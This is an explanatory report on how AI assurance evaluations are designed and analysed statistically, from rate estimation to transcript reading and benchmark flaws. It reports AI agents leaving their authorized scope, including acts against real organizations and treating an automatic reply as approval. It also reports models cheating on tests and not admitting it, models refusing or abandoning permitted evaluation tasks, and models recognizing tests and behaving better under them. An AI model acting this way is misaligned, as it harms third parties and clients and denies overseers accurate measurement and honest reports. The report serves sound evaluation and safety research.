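# Probabilistic modelling and language model experience in AI assurance research

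## What assurance work is, and the two kinds of background it draws on

AI assurance means gathering evidence about an AI system and judging whether the evidence justifies a stated claim, most often that the system is safe enough for a particular use. Developers assure their own models, organizations that deploy them also run checks, and independent firms and government institutes do the work for others. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes assurance as a set of ways to "measure, evaluate and communicate the trustworthiness of AI systems" and puts the British market at over 524 companies. Providers report trouble finding people with the full range of skills, which may include machine learning, law, governance and standards, and the government says the right combination is still unclear. The measuring part of the work draws particularly on probabilistic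 modelling, which describes data and uncertainty with explicit probability models, and on hands-on experience with large language models, the systems behind chatbots and software agents.

Much of the evidence comes from evaluations, which are structured tests of a model's capabilities or behaviour. An evaluation consists of items, which are single questions or tasks, and each attempt by a model at one item is a run. A benchmark is a fixed set of items that evaluators use to compare models. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a group of government bodies called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, notes that some people instead call a single test a "benchmark" and keep "evaluation" for the whole testing activity.

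Assurance work produces claims that people act on when they release a model, buy it or give it access to a network, and getting from a benchmark score to such a claim takes a separate argument. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes an example from late 2026, in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had language models attack a simulated company network with serious defences. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of the target systems in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The result is clear evidence of the models' capability, but much weaker evidence about the danger to any particular company's network, because AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no human defenders watched the network, one of Windows's main protections for stored credentials was off,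 and a router fault gave the models a better starting position than the designers intended. The deputy technology chief of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the test as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organization, but still told organizations to revisit their risk assessments.

### From a claim to a decision

Suppose a company wants to use an AI agent to test the security of a client's computers. The agent is a language model inside a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and memory and runs it in repeated steps. The client lists the machines that the agent may access, and everything else is out of scope.

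The claim might be that, with these tools and instructions, the agent acts outside its authorized scope in fewer than one run in ten. (A real client would want a far smaller number, but one in ten makes the arithmetic easy to follow.) To test the claim, an evaluator builds tasks that resemble the real job, includes some tempting ways to go out of scope, runs the agent many times and counts the runs in which it takes one. The count gives an estimate of the rate, with a range around it. Somebody then compares the estimate with the threshold and decides whether to deploy the agent, restrict it or send it back. The threshold should be set before the results are known. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which dates from before February 2025, set a goal of defining in advance which results would count as crossing a line. At that time AISI also judged the science too young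 for an outside evaluator to certify a system as safe. Evaluators now often write out the whole argument from evidence to claim as a "safety case".

AISI has run a test much like this one. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on simulated software outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* adds that the GPT-5.5 result came from a smaller set of tests, so it is weaker evidence than the other two.

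Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reported that OpenAI dropped the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, based on internal tests. OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and authorization and on telling users what it had done. AISI measured its 29.2% on GPT-6 Astra with the filters that normally block cyberattacks switched off, so the figure doesn't apply to GPT-6.1 Astra or to the public product.

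### Why the same prompt can pass once and fail once

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and feeds the longer text back into the model, which computes a fresh set of probabilities for the next draw. The loop continues until the model produces a token that marks the end. For a prompt x, the probability of a whole response y₁, y₂, …, y_m is therefore a product:

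P(y₁, …, y_m | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_m | x, y₁, …, y_{m−1})

One early draw can send the rest of the text down a different path, since every later probability depends on it.

The evaluator can adjust how random the draws are by changing a setting called temperature, T. The model gives each token a score z, and the software turns the scores into probabilities proportional to exp(z/T). A low temperature concentrates the probability on the top-scoring tokens, and at zero the software takes the highest-scoring one. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that outputs can still vary at temperature zero, for instance because a provider processes many users' requests together in batches.

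An agent's scaffold carries out some of the model's text as commands, so small probabilities add up over a long run. Suppose an agent reaches 20 points in a task where it could leave its scope, with a 2% chance of doing so at each. If the outcomes at those points are independent, the chance that it leaves at least once is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. Two runs with the same prompt and settings will then often end differently. Whether the agent stays in scope therefore has no yes-or-no answer. It leaves at some rate under given conditions, and a single run reveals very little about that rate.

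### What the rate is a rate of

An evaluation's estimand is the exact quantity it is meant to estimate. The same logs can give quite different numbers depending on which estimand is chosen. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cyber test in July 2026 in which some agents acted against real people and organizations on the open internet. AISI counted 10 such runs out of 122, or 8%, across seven models. Nine of the ten came from the 43 runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5 (21%), and one came from the 35 runs of GPT-5.6 Sol (about 3%). The other five models had none in 44 runs. The 8% is an average weighted by how often AISI ran each model, so it is not the rate for any one of them. AISI wrote that it could not yet say how likely the behaviour is in other contexts.

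The definition of the event matters just as much. In its account of the July test, OpenAI said that the simulated network was the intended boundary, but that nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could and could not use their internet access. Two tests can also rank the same pair of models differently. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that the model was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take destructive or unauthorized actions in realistic browsing and office environments. In AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra took the actions being counted much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. Both findings can be correct because the tests used different tasks and counted different actions. A buyer has to know which test resembles the intended use.

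An evaluator must also choose whether to estimate the agent's expected score on the test's own items or on the whole population of tasks they represent. Let θᵢ be the chance that one run at item i ends with an out-of-scope action. For a test with n items, the first quantity is the average of θ₁, …, θₙ, and the second is the average of θᵢ over the whole population. *New Report*, from the US standards institute NIST, announces a statistical study that calls the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy. The word "accuracy" comes from tests with right answers, but the distinction applies to any score.

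A benchmark figure and an estimate for the wider population of tasks need different ranges of uncertainty. For example, an agent might leave its scope every time on 10 of a benchmark's 20 tasks and never on the other 10. Running each task once gives the benchmark figure, 50%, exactly. As an estimate for the wider population, that 50% has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 20), or about 11 percentage points. Running every task a hundred times would not reduce this error, because it comes from having sampled only 20 tasks. If the agent instead had an even chance of leaving its scope on every task in the population, repeated runs would reduce the error in both figures. NIST warns that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

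### Ten runs, three of them out of scope

Suppose the evaluator draws ten tasks at random from the population of interest, runs the agent once on each, and finds an out-of-scope action in three. Statisticians call the event that they count a "success", even where it is an unwelcome one. Let θ be the agent's rate over the whole population. If the runs are independent, the probability of exactly 3 successes in 10 is

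P(3 | θ) = 120 × θ³ × (1 − θ)⁷

The likelihood is this probability treated as a function of θ, with the data held fixed. It is about 0.27 at θ = 0.3 and about 0.01 at θ = 0.05, so the ten runs support a rate of 30% over one of 5% by roughly 25 to 1.

To get from there to a probability for θ itself, Bayesian statistics starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the analyst believes about θ before seeing the data. The distribution after seeing the data, called the posterior, is proportional to the prior times the likelihood. A Beta prior makes the posterior easy to calculate. Beta(a, b) has a density proportional to θ^(a−1) × (1 − θ)^(b−1) and a mean of a/(a + b), and after k successes in n runs it becomes Beta(a + k, b + n − k). For example, a uniform prior, which treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally plausible, is Beta(1, 1). After three successes in ten runs,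 it becomes Beta(4, 8), with a mean of 4/12, or about 0.33.

The middle 95% of Beta(4, 8) runs from 0.11 to 0.61. This is a credible interval, meaning that θ lies inside it with 95% probability given the data, the model and the prior. The posterior probability that the rate is below one in ten, as claimed, is only about 2%, so the agent does not meet the claim. Had all ten runs been clean, the posterior would be Beta(1, 11), with a 31% probability that the true rate is above one in ten. Ten clean runs would therefore be weak evidence for even this lenient claim. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

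A confidence interval does not use a prior. It comes from a procedure that, if the whole study were repeated many times, would produce a range containing the true value in a stated share of the repetitions, say 95%. One standard procedure, the Clopper–Pearson method, gives a 95% interval of 0.07 to 0.65 for 3 in 10. The 95% describes the procedure, but readers often mistake it for the probability that θ lies between 0.07 and 0.65.

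Critics often object that priors let the analyst's opinion influence the result, and with ten runs they do. An analyst who had seen earlier versions of the agent behave well might start from Beta(1, 19), with a mean of 5%, and end at Beta(4, 26), with a mean of 13% instead of 33%. With 300 successes in 1,000 runs, both analysts would arrive at about 30%. The practical answer is to publish the prior and show how much the conclusion changes under a different one.

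Those 1,000 runs also illustrate two kinds of uncertainty that people tend to lump together. After the runs, the evaluator knows the rate to within about three percentage points but still cannot tell whether the next run will stay in scope. More testing makes the estimate of the rate more precise, but it doesn't reduce the randomness in the outputs, which changes only when somebody changes the agent or its surroundings.

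### What each background supplies

Probabilistic modelling makes explicit how the data arose and what conclusions they can support. The calculation above assumed that the tasks were a random draw from the right population, that the runs were independent and that the grader made no mistakes. Writing these assumptions down lets other people check them. The independence assumption would fail for AISI's July test. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing accounts it had set up, and later agents found and used them. The ten out-of-scope runs were therefore not ten separate pieces of evidence, and a textbook interval around 10 in 122 would be too narrow.

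People learned that by searching the transcripts and knowing what to look for, which the counts alone could not have shown. Language model experience contributes this knowledge of what produced the data and what may have corrupted them. In the same test, misconfigured prompts led agents in some runs to treat the task as impossible unless they left the scope, so those runs measured behaviour on a broken task. The prompts do not explain everything, as AISI found similar behaviour in runs where the agent had the instructions it needed. In the later simulations, Help Net Security reported, GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. Whether such a run counts as a violation depends on the set-up, and the answer changes the number of violations counted. AISI said the main limitation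 of that study was that the model may have behaved differently after picking up signs that its environment was simulated.

Without this knowledge, good statistics can make a bad number look reliable. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* gives the example of a coding benchmark whose scores were highly stable, but whose items came from a popular tutorial site that the top-scoring models had seen in training. More items and better estimators would only measure the wrong quantity more precisely.

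The opposite mistake is at least as easy to make. An engineer who knows agents well builds one realistic scenario, fixes every bug in it, reads all the transcripts and runs it 1,000 times. The agent leaves its scope in 300 runs, so the engineer reports a rate of 30%, plus or minus three points. That figure is right for the scenario, but the client wanted to know about the whole range of tasks the agent will meet, and the engineer has sampled only one task from that range.

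## What experience with language models adds to the design of a test

A company that wants to sell an AI agent as a security tester needs to know how well the agent finds weaknesses and how often it leaves its authorized scope. Both measurements depend on settings the evaluator chooses before the first run. A test with badly chosen settings usually still finishes and produces a believable number, and it takes someone who has worked with language models to notice in the logs that something went wrong.

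### Settings that change the result

When every model gets the same prompt, that prompt may suit some models badly, and their results then reveal little about what they could do with a better one. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) therefore advises evaluators to grade all models' outputs in the same way but to decide how far to standardize the prompts based on the purpose of the test. If a company will ship its agent with one fixed prompt, the test should use that prompt. If the test is meant to measure what a determined attacker could get out of several models, each model should have a prompt that works for it. Signs of a poor prompt include answers in the wrong format, misread instructions and scores that change sharply when the evaluator rephrases a task.

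The software also wraps each prompt in a chat template, a fixed pattern of markers that separates the user's text from the model's. Anyone who runs an open model on their own machines has to supply the right template, because a good model may ramble or ignore instructions with the wrong one. NAAIMES lists template errors, bugs in the serving software and quantization (storing a model's numbers at lower precision to save memory) among the faults that are hard to see in aggregate results. It recommends running a few items first, comparing the scores with those the developer published, and investigating any large gap.

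Temperature affects the spread of the results as well as their average. Ten runs at temperature zero may give ten nearly identical transcripts, which together provide little more information than one run. If the finished product runs at a higher temperature, the test has also missed what the agent does when the model samples less likely outputs. AISI searches for the temperature that gives the strongest performance when it measures a model's capabilities. That method would be wrong for measuring how often an agent leaves its scope in ordinary use.

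A token budget caps how much text an agent can process in a run. Long tasks hit the cap first, so AISI points out that failure on a long task may reflect the budget rather than the agent's ability. One of AISI's simulated attacks would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours, and no model completed it until AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*, models solved about 8% of AISI's cyber tasks only with budgets above 10 million tokens. A cluster of failures exactly at the limit is a sign of this problem. Statisticians call such runs censored because the evaluator knows that the agent had not finished by that point, but not whether it would have finished later.

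Reasoning effort needs a similar check, because the setting does not always take effect. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* studied nine models on 71 hacking tasks, with reasoning set to "high" and a limit of 4,096 reasoning tokens per message, yet one developer's reasoning models hardly used any.

In the same study, some models fit the scaffold poorly. AISI told the agents to call a tool at every turn, and when an agent did not, the software inserted a message telling it to carry on. Three models called a tool in fewer than 75% of their messages. The extra prompts took up space in the context window, the limited text a model can take in at once, and may have lowered performance further. AISI thinks different prompts might have made the models call tools more often, so some of these failures may reflect the scaffold more than the models' hacking skills.

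Evaluators also decide how many attempts to allow. Many of them report pass@k, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a task that the model solves with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If an agent has a 10% chance of success per attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts (its pass@10) is 65%. The 65% is the relevant figure for an attacker who can retry freely and recognize success, and the 10% for a client who will run the agent once. Two models with the same average success rate can also have different pass@k scores on a whole test. A model with a 10% chance on every task has a pass@10 of 65%, but a model that always solves a tenth of the tasks and never solves the others stays at 10%. If two published scores for the same model differ widely, one of the first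 things to check is whether they used the same k.

It is often unclear whether refusals and truncated outputs should count in the denominator of a success rate. Suppose that in 100 attempts a model refuses 30 times, solves the task 28 times and fails 42 times. Its success rate is 28% over all attempts, or 40% over those it did not refuse. The 40% is a fair estimate of its ability on the whole set only if the refused tasks were about as hard as the others, and models may well refuse the tasks that look most dangerous. Without that assumption, the rate could have been anywhere from 28% to 58%, depending on how many of the 30 refused attempts the model would have solved. A length limit that cuts off an answer causes the same problem, because the grading software finds no final answer and marks the attempt wrong. Searching for stock refusal phrases and recording why each run stopped will catch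 most of these cases.

### Eliciting a model's best performance

Elicitation means bringing out a model's best performance in a test, for instance with better prompts, more tools or a scaffold that picks the best of several answers. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (July 2025) cites research in which the gains were comparable to those from using 5 to 20 times more computing power in training. An evaluator who skips this work may badly underestimate a dangerous capability, but careless elicitation can also produce an overestimate.

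People overestimate a prompt's success rate when they tune and test it on the same items. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 prompts on 50 items, and every prompt has a true success rate of 50%. Each score has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so if the errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 63% on average by luck. That prompt would average 50% on fresh items.

The evaluator therefore begins by dividing the items. NAAIMES, which refers evaluators to AISI's protocol for the details, suggests 2 to 5 items for free exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final test, with no overlap. These shares are a rule of thumb, because the absolute number of items available for tuning is what counts. The evaluator then defines a baseline, such as the model with a plain prompt and the default tools, decides how to analyse the comparison, and runs a small pilot to catch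 broken tools before the expensive runs.

During tuning, the evaluator changes the prompt, tools or settings, compares each version with the baseline on the same tuning items, and records what changed, why, and the effect. AISI's checklist includes fixing egregious failures, making sure that the agent uses its tools properly, and trying the prompt techniques that might help. METR (2024), a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, separates "spurious" failures, which a little more work on the set-up would fix, from "real" ones. Evaluators may fix spurious failures even in the final test. They should make a good-faith effort to fix real failures on the development items, but should not fix any that remain in the final test.

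Once the configuration is fixed, the evaluator runs it on the final items and reports the result, the ideas that failed and the effort spent. The effort matters most when comparing models, because if one was tuned for two weeks and another for an afternoon, the gap between their scores partly reflects the difference in tuning. AISI has said that a key question in setting baselines is how much tailored work to do for each model.

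Holding items back for a final test also makes the final score less precise, because it is based on fewer items. An evaluator with 100 items might keep 25 for the final test, and a score of 50% on 25 items has a standard error of 10 percentage points. With so few items, it may be better to reuse a configuration that worked on a similar test and use nearly all the items for measurement.

How hard the evaluator should tune the prompt depends on the claim. To estimate what a skilled attacker could achieve, the evaluator should tune it about as hard as that attacker would. To answer the security company's question about scope, the evaluator should instead use a prompt that people will use in practice, because any other prompt would give a rate that doesn't reflect actual use.

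### Reading the transcripts

A transcript records a run's instructions, the model's messages and reasoning, its tool calls and what the tools returned. In October 2025, AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* explained why evaluators should study transcripts as well as pass rates. A pass rate does not show whether an agent failed because it lacked the ability, refused the task or hit a software bug. Two agents with the same pass rate may also behave very differently. For example, one may be more prone to disruptive actions or false progress reports. Nor does the rate show how much an agent would improve with more elicitation.

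In AISI's test case, nine models each attempted 71 tasks ten times, producing 6,390 transcripts, many longer than 10,000 words. The researchers first read a sample of failed runs from ten tasks and noted anything odd. They then measured the length and composition of all the transcripts, searched for key phrases, and had a language model label the messages in a subset.

One model, which AISI anonymized as B4, kept refusing. About 30% of its transcripts ran to roughly 800 messages, and in those, 95% of the model's messages were some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". It usually entered these refusals through the tool for submitting answers, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. AISI acknowledged that it could not tell whether B4 could solve tasks it had never tried. Another model, B5, refused in 10% of its transcripts, and 31% contained a warning about the developer's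 usage policy. B5 was its developer's newest model and solved 55% of the tasks at least once. That score was among the best in the study, but it may still understate what B5 could do.

Three other models gave up gradually. In 20–60% of their messages on ten tasks that no model solved, they said the task was impossible, asked for more information or told the user what to do.

The study shows that the pass rates had faults but does not show how large the resulting errors were. AISI did not test which problems different prompting would fix, and it assumed the labelling model's output was accurate. It has since advised evaluators to check a subset of such labels against human judgement, using several annotators when the question is subjective. NIST (2025) described a tool that has three models review each transcript for cheating and flags the transcript if their average confidence is at least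 5 out of 10.

Simple probability helps to decide how many transcripts to read. If a fault affects 5% of transcripts, a random sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one affected transcript, because 1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.95. The sample should include successful runs. AISI's first reading covered only failed runs, which is a good way to find refusals but would miss an agent that passed by cheating.

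### When the model cheats

Cheating made METR's measurement of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 almost impossible to interpret. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model would complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR (2026) caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had run on the same scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task disallows. On one task, the model's intermediate submissions included code that exposed the hidden tests. On another, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

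METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

A simple example shows why the results differ so much. Suppose a model makes one attempt at each of ten long tasks, solving two properly, cheating on five and failing three. Its success rate can be correctly calculated as 20% if cheating counts as failure, 40% if the evaluator discards those runs, or 70% if cheating counts as success, but each figure measures a different quantity.

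The right treatment depends on what the number is for, so no formula can determine it. A customer who wants work done within the rules should count cheating as failure, since a program that only fools the tests is useless. This may understate the model's ability, because the model might have solved some of the tasks honestly if the shortcuts had been closed. Discarding the runs with cheating assumes that the model would have done about as well on them as on the rest. In METR's case, it also left no data for several of the long tasks that were most informative. Counting cheating as success measures how often the model can get past the grader by any means, which could interest someone worried about sabotage but is a poor guide to useful work.

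METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art on software and research tasks, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions. METR also believes that the wording of the prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the cheating rate depends partly on the test's design.

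A model's own account is not a reliable way to detect cheating. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published by AISI in July 2026, reports that every model examined tried to cheat on some of the institute's cyber tests. When AISI asked them afterwards, the models did not consistently admit it, and they described their actions as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not discuss the cheating. AISI used a language model to monitor the runs and treats the measured cheating rates as lower bounds, since the monitor may miss cases.

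### When the test itself is wrong

Reading a test's items can uncover errors that no confidence interval reflects. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems, each with hidden tests that check the model's fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of the 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and at least 59.4% of the 138 had material flaws in their tests or descriptions. In 35.5%, the tests demanded particular implementation details, and in 18.8% they checked for functions that the description never mentioned. For example, one set of tests imported a function named "get_annotation", which the problem never mentions, so many valid solutions failed.

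OpenAI audited only problems that o3 had difficulty solving, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500. This is still far larger than the sampling error, since the best reported score at the time was 80.9%, with a standard 95% interval of about 3.4 percentage points either way. The interval describes how much the score might vary on a different sample of similar items, including items with similar flaws.

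OpenAI also found errors that raised scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible, and on one of them its reasoning referred to release notes that revealed an unstated requirement. All the leading models that OpenAI probed could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks, so they had seen some of the material in training. The final percentage doesn't show how much flawed tests lowered the score or how much prior exposure raised it.

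OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks, and engineers judged 249 of them faulty. The flaws included tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers did not review the other 445 tasks, so the true number could be higher.

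### When the model recognizes the test

Even a sound test with honest runs can mislead if the model behaves differently because it recognizes the test. This is evaluation awareness, and it matters to an evaluator because it can create a gap between behaviour under test and behaviour in deployment. Suppose an agent recognizes a test in a share r of runs. It leaves its scope at rate a when it recognizes the test and at rate b when it does not. The evaluation then estimates

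r × a + (1 − r) × b

If the agent takes its deployed work to be real, it will leave its scope in deployment at a rate close to b. With r = 80%, a = 2% and b = 20%, the evaluator would measure a rate of 5.6% and conclude that the agent meets the company's 10% limit, although it would leave its scope in about 20% of deployed runs.

Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that models' awareness of being evaluated emerges during training and is not an accident of badly specified environments. His evidence includes Apollo's September 2025 work with OpenAI on reducing scheming and Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.5 voiced this awareness more often as its training progressed.

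Measurements from 2026 suggest that a model's written answers are a poor guide to whether it recognizes a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the think tank IAPS, reports on tests that AISI ran for Anthropic, in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to separate benchmark questions from real users' messages in six smaller open models. Given one random example of each, the probe ranked the two correctly more than 70% of the time at the best layer of every model, compared with 50% for guessing. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness, and the probe's score hardly predicted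 which answers did. Benchmark questions also differ from ordinary chat in style and subject, so the probe may be partly detecting that difference.

It is harder to establish whether recognizing a test changes a model's behaviour. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes an experiment from Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6. When Anthropic suppressed one of the model's internal representations of being tested, misaligned behaviour increased moderately and the model mentioned tests less often. This suggests that some of the good behaviour depended on recognizing the test, though interfering with a model's internal activity may have other effects too. Apollo saw no egregious misalignment in the same model, but did not consider its results much evidence either way because the model so often said it was being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites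 a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. This is compatible with Anthropic's result if recognizing a test affects behaviour but mentioning it does not.

For the security agent, the evaluator could run a more realistic and a less realistic version of each item and compare the out-of-scope rates. A difference would show that how realistic an item looks affects the agent's behaviour. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence that it has no effect, because the agent might recognize both versions as tests.

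### A checklist before the analysis

NAAIMES regards it as best practice to write down, review and approve the planned experiments before work on the model begins. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes draft guidance in a similar order, from objectives through running the test to analysis and reporting. A plan for the security agent should settle these points:

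1. The claim, the threshold and the population of tasks, with a definition of "out of scope" that covers awkward cases such as an agent that asks for permission and gets an automatic reply.
2. The model version, provider, chat template, prompt, temperature, reasoning effort, tools and token budget, with a reason for each choice.
3. Which items are for exploration, for tuning and for the final test.
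4. The baseline, and a limit on tuning effort that applies equally to every model in the comparison.
5. The number of runs per item and the way to combine them, such as an average or pass@k.
6. How to count refusals, truncated answers, crashes and runs that exhaust the budget.
7. How to count cheating in the main result, and which alternative treatments to report beside it.
8. Who will inspect the items and their grading, including items that every model fails and items that a model solves when it shouldn't be able to.
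9. How many transcripts to read, drawn at random from successes and failures, and how to check any automated labels.
10. What signs of evaluation awareness to record, and which items to run in more than one version.
11. Which results would lead the company to deploy, restrict or rework the agent, and who must approve and record any departure from the plan.

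## Estimating a rate from few, repeated and imperfectly graded runs

Once the runs are finished, the evaluator has a count of successes and must work out what it reveals about the underlying rate. Demanding tests often leave a very small count. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes attacks on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to control. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer checkpoint, meaning a later version of the same model, finished in 6 of 10, according to the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

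All ten runs were on a single item, so the results apply only to this network, with AISI's tools and a budget of up to 100 million tokens.

### Three successes in ten

The most familiar 95% interval, the normal approximation, takes the observed rate p̂ and goes 1.96 standard errors either way:

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

For 3 successes in 10 runs, the 95% normal-approximation interval is 2% to 58%. Its standard error comes from the observed rate, so an unluckily low count makes the interval too narrow as well as too low. At 0 or 10 successes, the interval has no width.

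The Wilson interval contains every candidate rate θ that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, with the standard error calculated from θ itself. Solving for θ gives the two ends, with z = 1.96:

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval uses the binomial distribution directly. It runs from 7%, the rate at which three or more successes would have a 2.5% chance, to 65%, the rate at which three or fewer would have the same chance.

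| Method | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 | Coverage if the true rate is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 2% to 58% | 30% to 90% | 84% |
| Wilson | 11% to 60% | 31% to 83% | 92% |
| Exact | 7% to 65% | 26% to 88% | 99% |
| Credible interval, uniform prior | 11% to 61% | 31% to 83% | 92% |

The last column gives the chance that ten runs would produce an interval containing the true rate. The normal approximation's interval misses the true rate about one time in six, instead of the intended one in twenty. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend the Wilson or the Bayesian interval and consider the exact one wider than necessary. The extra width may be worth having for a safety claim, because the exact interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time whatever that rate is, while the Wilson interval only comes close to 95% on average.

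AISI's charts of the attack show a band from the worst run to the best. The band is a good way to see how much single runs differ, but a reader could easily mistake it for a confidence interval. It tends to widen as AISI adds runs, whereas a confidence interval for the average would narrow.

### Is the newer checkpoint better?

Fisher's exact test starts from the total, which is 9 completions in 20 attempts. If both checkpoints had the same success rate, every way of spreading the 9 completions over the 20 attempts would be equally likely, and the chance that exactly k of them fell to the older checkpoint would be

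C(10, k) × C(10, 9 − k) / C(20, 9)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The chance of three or fewer is 18.5%. An equally uneven split in the other direction has the same chance, so the two-sided p-value is 0.37.

A Bayesian analysis with uniform priors gives the older checkpoint's rate the posterior Beta(4, 8) and the newer one's Beta(7, 5). The newer checkpoint has the higher rate in about 90% of pairs of rates drawn from these two distributions.

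The p-value of 0.37 and the probability of 0.90 are both correct, but they measure different things. The p-value is the chance of a split at least this uneven if the checkpoints were equally good, so the data would not be surprising in that case. The 0.90 is the probability that the newer checkpoint has the higher rate, given the data and the priors. Uniform priors also give zero probability to the two rates being exactly equal, which is the null hypothesis of Fisher's test.

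The priors account for part of the gap between the figures. Bowyer and colleagues cite Altham's 1969 result that Fisher's test matches a Bayesian analysis with very conservative priors. Here they would be Beta(1, 0) for the older checkpoint, which favours rates near 100%, and Beta(0, 1) for the newer one, which favours rates near zero. With those priors, the probability that the newer checkpoint is better drops to 81.5%, and the remaining 18.5% equals the one-sided p-value from Fisher's test.

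A high p-value was also likely even if the checkpoints do differ. If their true rates were 30% and 60%, ten runs each would give p below 0.05 only about 12% of the time. AISI would need about 40 runs of each checkpoint for an 80% chance of detecting that difference by the usual formula, and a few more for Fisher's test. A network defender should probably act on the 0.90 already, since preparing for a better attacker costs little compared with a break-in, but a researcher needs more runs before publishing the claim that further training improved the model.

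With only ten runs, one more completion raises the estimated rate by ten percentage points. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported 2 completions in 10 for GPT-5.5 on the same network, and AISI's later post reported 3 in 10. The exact confidence interval for 2 in 10 (3% to 56%) overlaps almost completely with the one for 3 in 10.

### Miller's error bars, and where they fail

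Most current advice on error bars for evaluations starts from *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, by Evan Miller at Anthropic (2024). Miller treats a test's questions as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population, so his error bars apply to accuracy across that population, or generalized accuracy. He recommends reporting a standard error and the number of questions with every score, adjusting the standard error when questions come in related groups, and reducing it by running each question several times. He also recommends comparing two models question by question and calculating in advance whether the test is large enough to detect the difference of interest.

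Miller's standard errors rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which the average of many independent scores has a nearly normal distribution. Bowyer and colleagues accept that this works for thousands of questions, but object that specialized tests often have only tens or hundreds. They simulated tests with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, where they knew the true accuracy, and counted how often each kind of interval contained it. At 100 questions, the normal approximation's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and it did worse on smaller tests. The bootstrap, which resamples the observed scores to see how much their average varies, also fell short. When questions were related, Miller's adjustment fell short too, and only a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each group of questions had the right coverage at every test size.

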